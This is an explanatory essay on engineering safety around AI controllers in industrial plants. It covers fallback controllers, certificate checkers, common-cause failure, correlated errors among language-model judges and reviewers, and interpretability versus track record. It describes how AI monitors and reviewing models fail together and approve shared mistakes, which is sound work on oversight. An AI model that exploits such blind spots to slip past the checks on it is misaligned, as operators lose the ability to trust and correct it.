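A programmer could find and correct a faulty line in the Therac-25's code. A learned model has no such line, so the argument for keeping hardware backups is at least as strong. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, wrote that software still often replaced hardware backups and often controlled those that remained. The compressor's engineer should make sure that the AI cannot switch off the relay or change its limit.

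### Handing control to a simpler controller

A relay that stops the machine is crude when the plant could safely keep running at reduced performance. The *Simplex architecture* lets it do so by pairing the AI with a simpler controller that engineers have verified. A decision module monitors the plant and switches to the simpler controller when the AI might put the plant in a state it could not recover from. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and second brakes.

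The hard part is deciding when to switch to the simpler controller, because the switch has to happen while that controller can still keep the system safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car has broken no rule because it has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a crash.

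A storage tank makes the rule concrete. The tank overflows at 10 metres, and an AI controls the inlet valve. The simpler controller has one action, which is to close that valve. At full flow the level rises by 1 centimetre a second. The decision module checks every 10 seconds, so the level can rise 0.1 metres before the next check. The valve takes 60 seconds to close. Flow falls steadily to zero over that time and averages half its full rate, which adds another 0.3 metres. The level gauge may read 0.1 metres too low. The AI may keep control only while

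L + rΔt + rT/2 + e ≤ 10 metres

where L is the measured level, r the fastest rise, Δt the time between checks, T the closing time and e the gauge error. With these numbers, the decision module must switch when L exceeds 9.5 metres. If the engineers set the switch at 10 metres instead, the tank could overflow by the equivalent of 40 centimetres even with a perfect gauge and a decision module that worked exactly as they designed it.

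The margin costs storage, because the AI can never use the top of the tank. A slower valve makes the loss larger.

| Time for the valve to close | Switch above | Capacity the AI cannot use |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 9.7 m | 3% |
| 60 seconds | 9.5 m | 5% |
| 180 seconds | 8.9 m | 11% |

A plant that wants more from its AI may therefore gain more by buying a faster valve than by buying a better model.

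This rule assumes the worst possible inflow in every interval. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the same technique in general form, with a margin based on the fastest possible change and the time between checks. A less cautious rule uses the command the AI has just proposed. In *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the decision module calculates what would happen if the AI kept control for one more interval and the simpler controller then took over. Suppose the level is 9.6 metres and the AI proposes a small inflow that raises it by 1 millimetre a second. The level would rise 1 centimetre in the next interval and at most 3 more while the valve closes. Even allowing for gauge error, it would stay below 9.75 metres, so the AI may continue. This rule recovers some of the plant's capacity, but the decision module must correctly predict the plant's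 behaviour in real time.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that the backup controller need not be verified in advance either, because checks during operation can replace that verification. In their design, the backup proposes a sequence of commands that ends in a safe condition. If it later fails to produce a safe new sequence, the system follows the last one that passed the checks. They applied the method to simulated groups of F-16 aircraft flown by neural networks, which sometimes issued unsafe commands but never caused a collision.

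Unlike a test record, the tank's rule stays valid when the vendor updates the AI, because it contains nothing about the model. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers do not have to repeat the safety verification when the main controller changes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) calls this a separation of capability from authority, in which the learned controller proposes actions and the simpler parts determine whether they reach the plant.

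The rule depends on facts about the plant. If someone installs a pump that doubles the inflow, the switch has to come at 9.1 metres, and a decision module still set to 9.5 would let the tank overflow. Engineers therefore need to review the margin after every change to the equipment, but not after changes to the AI.

On the compressor, the AI's "run" is permission to continue, and the fallback is a controlled stop. Suppose a bearing is damaged at 130°C, heats by at most 1°C a second, and keeps turning for 20 seconds after the power goes off. With a check every second and a sensor error of 2°C, the stop must begin at 107°C, which is why the relay's limit is set there. If the AI also sets the compressor's speed, the fallback could be a fixed low speed that keeps some gas flowing. Either version protects against overheating but would miss a crack in the shaft that produced no heat.

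### What a cautious switch costs

A margin reduces capacity, and it can also make a protection intervene so often that people stop tolerating it. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system on F-16 fighters that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the aircraft level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

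The collision-avoidance system's developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To find an acceptable margin, researchers asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. Based on the results, the developers counted a recovery as a nuisance if it began more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Operators who face repeated needless shutdowns have a similar motive to bypass the relay.

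The plant also needs a rule for returning control to the AI. If the tank's AI regained control the moment the level fell to 9.5 metres, control might pass back and forth every few seconds and wear out the valve. Waiting until the level falls to 9 metres would avoid this but keep the AI out of use for longer.

An industrial project measured both safety and lost performance. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a safety architecture that the German research institute developed for the technology company Hitachi between August 2024 and March 2025. In a simulation, a robot arm had to move a workpiece to a target without hitting a worker who entered its space. The arm planned its movements with a model trained by reinforcement learning, which had no safety guarantee. The engineers listed the ways such a model can fail and surrounded it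 with protective, monitoring and checking functions, which they call an AI Safety Envelope.

Fraunhofer IKS ran 10,000 simulated scenarios and counted how many ended safely and how many ended with the job done. Every protective measure improved safety, and all of them together worked better than any one alone. In some scenarios, the safety envelope intervened although the AI would have finished safely without it. Fraunhofer IKS calls the lost productivity acceptable but reports neither the safety rate nor the completion rate, so a buyer cannot weigh the gain in safety against the lost work. The result is still useful evidence that the measures caught different faults. A factory would have to repeat the count with real sensors and real workers, because real workers do not move as the simulated one did.

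### Outputs that come with evidence

The tank's level gauge gives the decision module a number it can use directly, but other hazards take complicated software to recognise. A self-driving car may detect obstacles with LiDAR, a scanner that times the reflections of laser pulses, but snowflakes reflect the pulses too. A monitor that can tell snow from obstacles is likely to be too complicated to verify, while one simple enough to verify will either brake for snow or miss some real obstacles.

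In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) propose that a car's main software do the harder job of finding evidence that the road is clear, while a small trusted program only checks it. The main software selects laser reflections from beyond the car's stopping distance and submits them with its proposed action as a *certificate*. The laser scanner signs its readings cryptographically, so the main software can choose among them but cannot invent any.

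The small program checks that every reflection comes from beyond the stopping distance, that the reflections span the whole lane, and that the gaps between them are smaller than a set size. If all three hold, nothing taller and wider than the gaps can be within the stopping distance, because it would have blocked some of the pulses. The program doesn't need to recognise snow to establish this. Checking takes much less effort than finding, as it did with the routes drawn in the maze experiments.

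Jackson and colleagues tested the idea on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The checker accepted certificates in the confetti when the road was clear. When they altered the main software so that it wrongly discarded the cables as snow, the missing reflections left a gap and the checker rejected the certificate.

The checker had 32 lines of code, and the software that built the certificate had 2,162. This comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, since 2,064 of those 2,162 lines belonged to two general-purpose libraries. But the checker was short enough for the researchers to prove it correct by hand, which nobody could do for a large learned model.

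The guarantee covers only what the checker tests, so it could miss a tall, thin pole standing in a gap. A paper bag and a rock of the same size produce the same certificate. If a bug prevents the main software from assembling a valid certificate, the car stops even on an empty road. Jackson and colleagues admit this is a problem where stopping is risky.

Certificates suit industrial tasks where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. An AI might propose how much each of 50 power stations should generate in the next hour. Finding the cheapest safe combination is difficult, but a much simpler program can add up the outputs, compare them with demand and calculate whether any line would carry more than its rated current.

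The compressor is a harder case. A certificate for "run" could contain signed readings from every bearing, and a small program could confirm that they are recent, complete and within agreed limits. This would catch a monitor working from an hour-old data file, but it would not show that the bearings are sound. A laser reflection from 40 metres away is direct evidence that nothing blocked the pulse on the way, but engineers have no set of vibration readings that proves a bearing will last the week. If they had a short rule that did, they could use it instead of the model.

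### When no other instrument shows the hazard

All these checks require someone to be able to measure the hazard or test the evidence. Zheng and colleagues point out that runtime monitors can detect a broken safety condition only if the system exposes the relevant physical state. Limits and fallback controllers also need a safe state to put the system in. A compressor is safe once it is stopped and vented, but disconnecting an overloaded power line shifts its current onto neighbouring lines.

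A plant often buys an AI layer to detect something that no other instrument shows, and the better the layer does this, the less staff can check its output at the time. Suppose a compressor monitor recognises a faint vibration pattern three weeks before a bearing gets hot. When it shows "shut down", the technician finds a cool bearing and a normal reading on the portable meter. Those findings do not refute the warning, because an early fault would look the same. When it shows "run", nothing on site could reveal an early fault that it had missed.

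An engineer can check some outputs by waiting. A fault that no instrument detects today may be obvious in a month, so the engineer can ask the vendor for predictions that can be checked later, such as "this bearing will fail within 30 days". CISA's guidance includes a hypothetical example, a system that should detect generator failures 30 days ahead. If the crew replaces the bearing before the date, a workshop can still cut it open and look for damage. Confirmation comes too late for the operator who received the warning, but it builds a record of how often such warnings are right, which is system verification rather than output verification.

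To look for missed faults, the engineer can inspect a sample of the bearings the monitor has passed. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of them are damaged, she needs 59 sound bearings in a row. If the site opens four a year at planned overhauls, that will take about 15 years. She could pool results with other sites that run the same machine in similar service. Extra inspections would also shorten the wait, but each one reduces production, and a technician who opens a healthy bearing may let dirt in.

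While that evidence accumulates, the site can limit the harm from misses by letting the AI add alarms but not suppress any. Suppose the old limits catch 80 of 100 hazards and the AI catches 90, including 15 that the limits miss. Together they catch 95.

| Arrangement | Hazards caught out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Old limits alone | 80 |
| AI replaces the old limits | 90 |
| Either one can stop the machine | 95 |
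| Both must agree before the machine stops | 75 |

If either the AI or the old alarms can stop the machine, the automatic protection is no worse than before when the AI misses a fault. If the AI can veto the old alarms, perhaps because operators are tired of false ones, the plant is less safe than it was without the AI, even though the AI is the better detector.

Under this rule, the AI's false alarms add to the old ones, and the monitor described earlier produced about 20 false alarms for every real hazard. If the expected fault develops slowly enough, a site can reduce the disruption by having a lone AI alarm trigger an inspection instead of an automatic stop. The site also loses some of the savings that may have justified the purchase, such as those from fewer alarms or longer gaps between overhauls.

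People can undo the rule without touching the wiring. A crew that sees "run" every hour may listen less closely to the machine, like the students with a cockpit aid, and a manager may cancel the technician's monthly round. The relay would still work, but the plant would lose a check that caught what the relay missed. The engineer should therefore keep the rounds and overhaul dates that were in place before the monitor was installed, until inspections give her a reason to change them.

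## When is a second check independent of the first?

In the example above, the compressor's old limits missed 20 hazards out of 100 and the AI missed 10. If the misses were independent, both protections would miss about 2 of the 100 hazards (0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02). They both missed five, so the limits were more likely to miss a hazard if the AI had also missed it.

Two protections are *independent* if the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. The probability that both fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities only if they are independent. Suppose either of two channels can shut down the compressor by itself, and each fails on 1 demand in 100. If they are independent, both fail on 1 demand in 10,000.

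### The beta factor

A *common-cause failure* is one fault that defeats two or more supposedly separate protections. The simplest way to allow for it is the *beta-factor model*, which splits each channel's failures into two parts. A share β comes from causes that strike both channels at once, and the rest occur independently. If each channel fails with probability p, both fail together with probability

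((1 − β)p)² + βp

The first term covers coincidental failures and the second covers failures with a shared cause. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the result is 0.009² + 0.001 = 0.00108, or about 1 demand in 925. This is roughly ten times worse than 1 in 10,000 and moves the pair from the strict end of SIL 3 to just inside SIL 2.

Nearly all of that figure comes from the second term, so adding a third channel hardly helps if the shared cause strikes it too.

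| Share of failures with a shared cause (β) | Two channels fail together | Three channels fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,690 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 480 | 1 in 500 |

Real values of β appear higher than designers have assumed. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. They suggest values of 11 to 20 per cent for the main groups of safety equipment, including 15 per cent for process transmitters. The industry's data handbook had given 5 to 7 per cent, and a checklist in IEC 61508 gives at most 10 per cent for sensors and valves. Part of the gap may arise because the team counted devices that failed together even if they served different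 safety functions. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) updates the handbook and is the better source for current values.

### How dependence gets into an AI check

Hauge and colleagues distinguish the root cause of a common-cause failure from the *coupling factor*, which exposes several devices to that cause. A calibration mistake is a root cause. Having one technician calibrate every level transmitter on a tank is a coupling factor, because it exposes all of them to the same mistake.

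Coupling factors can be hard to see on a diagram of the safety functions. At one facility, several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. A single hydraulic unit powered all of them, and a recent overhaul had probably left air in its lines.

An AI check can share a cause of failure with the AI it checks in several ways.

| What the two checks share | Example on the compressor | A way to separate them |
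|---|---|---|
| A sensor | Two models read the same loose vibration probe | Give the second check its own probe, bracket and cable |
| Training data | Neither model has seen a recording of a cracked shaft | Use a second check that learned nothing from those recordings, such as a fixed limit |
| A base model or vendor | Two products adapt the same purchased model | Ask both vendors what they built on |
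| Maintenance | A technician sets two instruments against the same faulty reference | Use another person and another reference, on another day |
| The first answer | A reviewer reads "run" before looking at the trend | Have the reviewer record a judgement first |

Products with different brand names may share a base model, and only the vendors may know. People can also be swayed by the software's answer. In the drone experiment, participants gave up correct judgements after the software disagreed with them.

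Even two checks that share no parts or history can fail together, because some hazards are harder to detect than others. Suppose one hazard in ten is hard. Each check misses half of the hard hazards, at random, and none of the easy ones, so each misses 5 per cent overall. Both checks miss 2.5 per cent of hazards (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5), ten times the 0.25 per cent an engineer would get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

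### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers argued about independence long before machine learning reached control rooms. In *N-version programming*, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. If the programs fail independently, the majority will very rarely be wrong.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from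 all of them. The researchers then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

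Some of the shared faults were subtle mistakes in geometry. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the second case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so being taught in the same class does not explain them.

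Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. He wrote that the experiment measured only the experimenters' "casual programming process and their classroom programmers". The critics also called the task too small and the testing inadequate. They pointed to their own six-program study, in which only one of the 82 faults removed before acceptance occurred identically in two programs.

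In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the UCLA study had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures coincided. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA study that one of the critics had worked on also found that failures were not independent. It tested 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended.

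The reply is one side's account, but its evidence on independence is stronger than the critics'. Whether a stricter process would reduce shared faults is a separate question, and the critics had no controlled comparison showing that it would. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analysed the faults and concluded that minor changes in the development environment would not much reduce correlated failures.

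Knight and Leveson still found a benefit from extra versions. In their reply, they give an average failure rate of about 4 in 100,000 for groups of three programs, about 18 times better than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 1 in a million. A plant that installed three such programs and assumed their failures were independent could therefore underestimate its failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

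AI coding tools have made the experiment easy to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave AI agents from several vendors the same specification and had them write programs in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-test screening. On a million inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

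In the experiment, 158 pairs of faulty programs were written by different agents, and in 87 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the programs contained the same mistake, using the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But voting cannot remove a mistake that most of the programs share, and the worst groups of three failed 419 times.

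Comparing two vendors' monitors on the same recordings is a limited test of a decision layer. If an engineer investigates every disagreement and treats every agreement as correct, the test finds the errors that only one monitor makes but misses those that both make. The shared errors are the ones that would cause the pair to fail in service. Engineers proposed the same shortcut for conventional software, and Knight and Leveson warned that it depends on the programs not sharing faults.

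### Language models that make the same mistakes

A site might use one language model to advise operators and another to check the advice. The value of the second depends on how often it is wrong in the same cases as the first.

Two accurate models agree mostly because both are right, so their rate of agreement does not measure whether their errors are independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On another with 349 models, the rates were 42 per cent and about 13 per cent.

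When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the analysis controlled for company and architecture. In one extreme case, models from Google and the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

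This measure would be useless for the compressor, because a monitor that can display only "run" or "shut down" has only one possible wrong answer at a time, so two monitors that are both wrong always agree. An engineer needs to know how often both are wrong at once, compared with how often that would happen by chance.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this kind, which also takes account of the probabilities that models assign to each answer. For two-way decisions without those probabilities, it reduces to

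κ = (c − e) / (1 − e)

Here c is the share of cases in which the two models are both right or both wrong, and e is the share expected if they were independent. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would match in 82 per cent of cases if they were independent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they match in 94 per cent, κ is 0.67, where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means complete overlap. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. A plant that upgrades both its adviser and its checker may therefore get fewer errors overall, but a larger share of those errors may be common to both.

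Adding more models brings little extra independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences related to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts such a correlation, written φ, into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

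k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

At this correlation, any number of judges would be worth at most about 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91 per cent of the time. The panel scored 72.0 per cent and its best member 71.8. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence, so errors could overlap less in tasks with clear right answers, such as judging whether a bearing is damaged.

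Using judges from different model families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The 21 judges together were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but unlike Kohli's panel, they clearly beat every individual member. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. Shared training, unstated grading conventions or disagreement among the human graders could explain this correlation, and the data could not separate these explanations.

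### When one model reviews another

A reviewing model is most likely to approve a wrong answer when it would have given the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that reviewing models overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67 per cent of those from a Llama model made by Meta. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the researchers knew the answers, the Llama model got 51 per cent right and the small Qwen model 41 per cent.

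A reviewer can differ from the author in its model or in what it has seen. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts written by one model. Some reviews used the same model in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced the work. Others used a model from a different developer.

One review by the original model and one by an outside model together found 56.7 per cent of the planted errors, compared with 42.7 per cent for two fresh reviews by the original model. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the gain may have come as much from using a better reviewer as from using a different one. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original. The comparison is also less certain because Song could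 not fully confirm where some of the original model's review records came from.

The experiment only weakly supports the idea that a fresh session is enough. Reviews in a new session scored slightly higher than reviews in the original conversation, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Song also describes an earlier pilot in which reviewers that could see previous conclusions simply confirmed them. Withholding the first model's answer takes little effort, so a plant might as well do it.

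Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the planted errors. If a plant assistant recommends "run", a second language model is a useful extra check, but it probably adds less protection than a technician with a meter, because the meter reading does not depend on how either model interprets the shift log.

### Estimating dependence at a plant

An engineer can start by going through the failure log and recording, for each monitor failure, whether the second check also failed and why. This is difficult because joint failures are rare. By the zero-failure formula, she would need 299 monitor failures without a joint failure to show that fewer than 1 per cent of monitor failures are joint. If the monitor fails once per 100 demands, that would take about 30,000 demands.

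The Norwegian level transmitters show how much an estimate of β can depend on a few events. Among 346 devices, Hauge and colleagues found 54 dangerous failures that had stayed hidden until a test or a real demand. Of these, 41 occurred alone and 13 in three joint events, which affected nine, two and two transmitters. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24 per cent. Another standard formula counts each joint event as only two failures and gives 13 per cent. A third, which requires a guess at how many transmitters were exposed to each event, gives 18 per cent. Without the event that affected nine transmitters, the first two formulas would each give about 9 per cent.

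The log's dates also matter. Hauge and colleagues counted failures as joint only if staff found them during the same test or at about the same time in operation. If a technician miscalibrates two sensors and the site discovers one error in March and the other in September, the log may show two unrelated failures.

Pooling failure records across sites helps analysts estimate the probability of common-cause failures (CCF). Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* draws on failure reports from US nuclear plants over the most recent 15 years, and analysts have updated such estimates periodically since the early 2000s, according to Ma, Zhang and colleagues in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*. A monitor whose model is replaced every three months has no comparable failure record.

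Seeded faults produce data much faster. Suppose the engineer plays 200 recorded faults through the monitor and the second check, and each misses 20.

| | Second check catches it | Second check misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor catches it | 172 | 8 | 180 |
| Monitor misses it | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The second check catches 90 per cent of all the faults, so if it were independent of the monitor, it would be expected to miss two of the 20 faults that the monitor misses. It actually misses 12, which means it catches only 40 per cent of them, and this is the rate that matters for a backup. By Kohli's formula, the pair is worth about 1.3 independent checks. The estimate is rough, because 12 joint misses out of 20 are compatible with a true joint-miss rate on these faults of anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent.

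*JuryProbe* (2026) describes a similar test for panels of AI judges. The method plants corrupted facts, measures how often the judges miss the same one, and uses the result to decide which of their agreements to check against outside evidence.

To find a shared cable, clock or power supply, the engineer has to disturb the shared equipment itself, for example by disconnecting a power supply during a planned stop and seeing which protections no longer work. She cannot find these shared parts by feeding a recording separately into each model.

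An operator can also make two checks less dependent on each other by choosing ones that rely on different physical effects. A vibration probe and an oil thermometer are unlikely to fail for the same reason, although both will miss a fault that produces neither vibration nor heat. Hauge and colleagues recommend considering different measuring principles for liquid level, because a change in the liquid's density can cause errors in one kind of instrument. They see less benefit for pressure transmitters, whose performance varies less with conditions. However, technicians who service many kinds of device become less familiar with each one and may make more mistakes.

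None of these methods can establish near-perfect independence. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming it for extremely reliable software, and that the other arguments for it are too weak. But a rough estimate is far better than none. If two channels each fail on 1 demand in 100, assuming independence gives a joint failure once in 10,000 demands, while the three transmitter estimates range from about once in 730 to about once in 410.

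## Must an engineer see the reasoning, or is shown reliability enough?

An engineer can test the compressor monitor, give it a backup and estimate how often both fail together, and still not know why the screen shows "run". Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether she needs to know. Some argue that people should not rely on a model in a high-stakes decision unless they can follow its reasoning. Others argue that a record of reliability in thorough tests is enough, as it is for a thermometer.

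### The case for models that people can read

An *interpretable model*, such as a short list of rules, is simple enough for people to follow. Rudin (2018) argues for using such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, based on three premises. First, a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. Second, an interpretable model is its own explanation, so it avoids this problem. Third, when the data consist of meaningful measurements, interpretable models are usually about as accurate as opaque ones. If all three premises hold, a buyer gains little by choosing an opaque model.

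Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors as input. A model with three rules, based on age, sex and the number of past offences, did about as well on data from one Florida county.

A program can find such rules by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

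With λ at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. For the compressor, the result might be "if the bearing is above 95°C and vibration is above 6, shut down; otherwise run". An operator could predict the output from the gauges. But the formula can exclude useful rules when hazards are rare. If 100 checks in 100,000 involve a real hazard, a rule that catches all of them cuts the error rate by only 0.1 percentage points, so the program would leave it out and return "always run". To prevent this, the engineer has to make each miss count for much more than a false alarm.

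Readable rules also make it easier to add information the model does not use. COMPAS does not factor in the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. An operator with a rule list could see that it does not account for the bearing a technician replaced this morning.

### When will past success stop?

Models that follow different rules can have the same track record. Suppose all 12 bearing failures in an engineer's archive happened in winter. One model responds to a vibration pattern, and another responds to that pattern only when the air is cold. Both catch all 12 failures, but the second will miss a failure in July. If the engineer could read the second model's rule, she would see the problem.

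Real models have made similar mistakes. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the images, which identified the equipment and not the patient's condition. Another network, trained to predict deaths from pneumonia, rated patients with asthma as safer than average because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. The prediction was accurate under that practice, but using it to send those patients home would have been dangerous. A compressor's records can mislead a model in the same way. If crews have always stopped the machine when a bearing got hot, the records will show few hot bearings failing, and a model may learn that heat is a good sign.

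Testing can also reveal when the model will stop working. The engineer could replay a recorded failure with the air temperature changed to 25°C. But she would first have to suspect the air temperature, and a model with 20 inputs has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples of inputs that might interact. Reading the rule would show her which ones to worry about. She also needs to know the plant, because she can't learn from the rule that a contractor is about to fit a different make of bearing.

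Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, separates three things that a person might know about a program. Each exposes different faults.

| Kind of transparency | What someone knows | A fault it could expose on the compressor |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The rule that turns inputs into outputs | A hot bearing lowers the score |
| Structural | How the code carries out that rule | The code compares the score with 0.9 instead of 0.8 |
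| Run | What happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data | "Run" at 3 a.m. came from an hour-old file |

A large learned model mostly lacks functional transparency, but good logs can give a site much of the run transparency it needs, even if no one understands the weights.

Creel's argument for transparency is strongest when nobody can check a result by other means. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider have considered using deep learning to decide which particle collisions to keep. The sorting software keeps only 100 of the 600 million collisions detected each second, and some physicists want to understand the procedure that discards the rest. The monitor's "run" outputs pose the same difficulty, since nobody opens a bearing to check whether the output was right.

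### The case for a good record

Defenders of reliability often point to medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and lithium has steadied patients' moods for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed otherwise. Defenders argue that careful testing is a better guide than explanation wherever people understand causes poorly, and that rejecting a more accurate model because it is opaque can lead to avoidable deaths.

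The comparison with medicine applies only partly to a plant. Engineers understand a compressor far better than doctors understand mood, so they can reasonably ask for more explanation. Researchers can also count outcomes in thousands of patients in drug trials, whereas a dangerous condition may occur in one compressor only once in ten years. A track record is a good reason to trust a model that predicts a tank level every few minutes, because its errors show up quickly. For a rare shutdown, the record is too short to justify the same trust.

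Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, offer a general theory called *computational reliabilism*. It adapts the older philosophical idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. A person may therefore be justified in believing a computer simulation's result without following its steps, if the simulation is reliable. They name four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, agreement among different models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They consider expert knowledge alone weak evidence, and validation stronger.

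Agreement among models deserves more suspicion than Durán and Formanek give it, because separately written programs often share errors. Their example compares two simulations of an epidemic in Italy that started from identical conditions, so agreement between them could not have exposed a mistake in those conditions. Durán and Formanek do require reasons for trusting each source of evidence, and admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

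If "reliable" means right most of the time, the broken monitor that always displays "run" counts as reliable. The theory can avoid this result by judging reliability for a specific task, as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) does. The broken monitor is useless for detecting a failing bearing, so it would not count as reliable for that task.

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and argues that accuracy alone is not sufficient evidence of reliability. He discusses a network that classified more than 1,850 identity photographs as showing criminals or non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Durán argues that the score gives no scientific basis for judging from a face whether someone is a criminal, because criminality is a social and legal category. He holds that reliability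 also depends on whether the developers built sound domain knowledge into the system and whether its results survive criticism by other experts.

This concession brings the two sides closer. If the compressor's vendor must show that the inputs are physically connected to bearing damage, someone has to examine part of the basis for the output, though not every weight. Durán does not say how to weigh conflicting indicators, which an engineer with a good test score and doubtful inputs would need to know.

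Hatherley (2025) argues in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that whether the AI or the human is more reliable can depend on the group of cases. Suppose the monitor detects 95 per cent of hazards across the vendor's fleet and experienced crews detect 85 per cent. During cold starts at this site, however, the monitor has detected 6 out of 10 hazards and the crew 8. An operator facing a cold start should give more weight to the local figures, but they rest on only ten cases. Hatherley also cites evidence that updating a model can make people and AI perform worse together, even if the new model is better, because users have learned when to trust the old one.

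### Are human experts any easier to see into?

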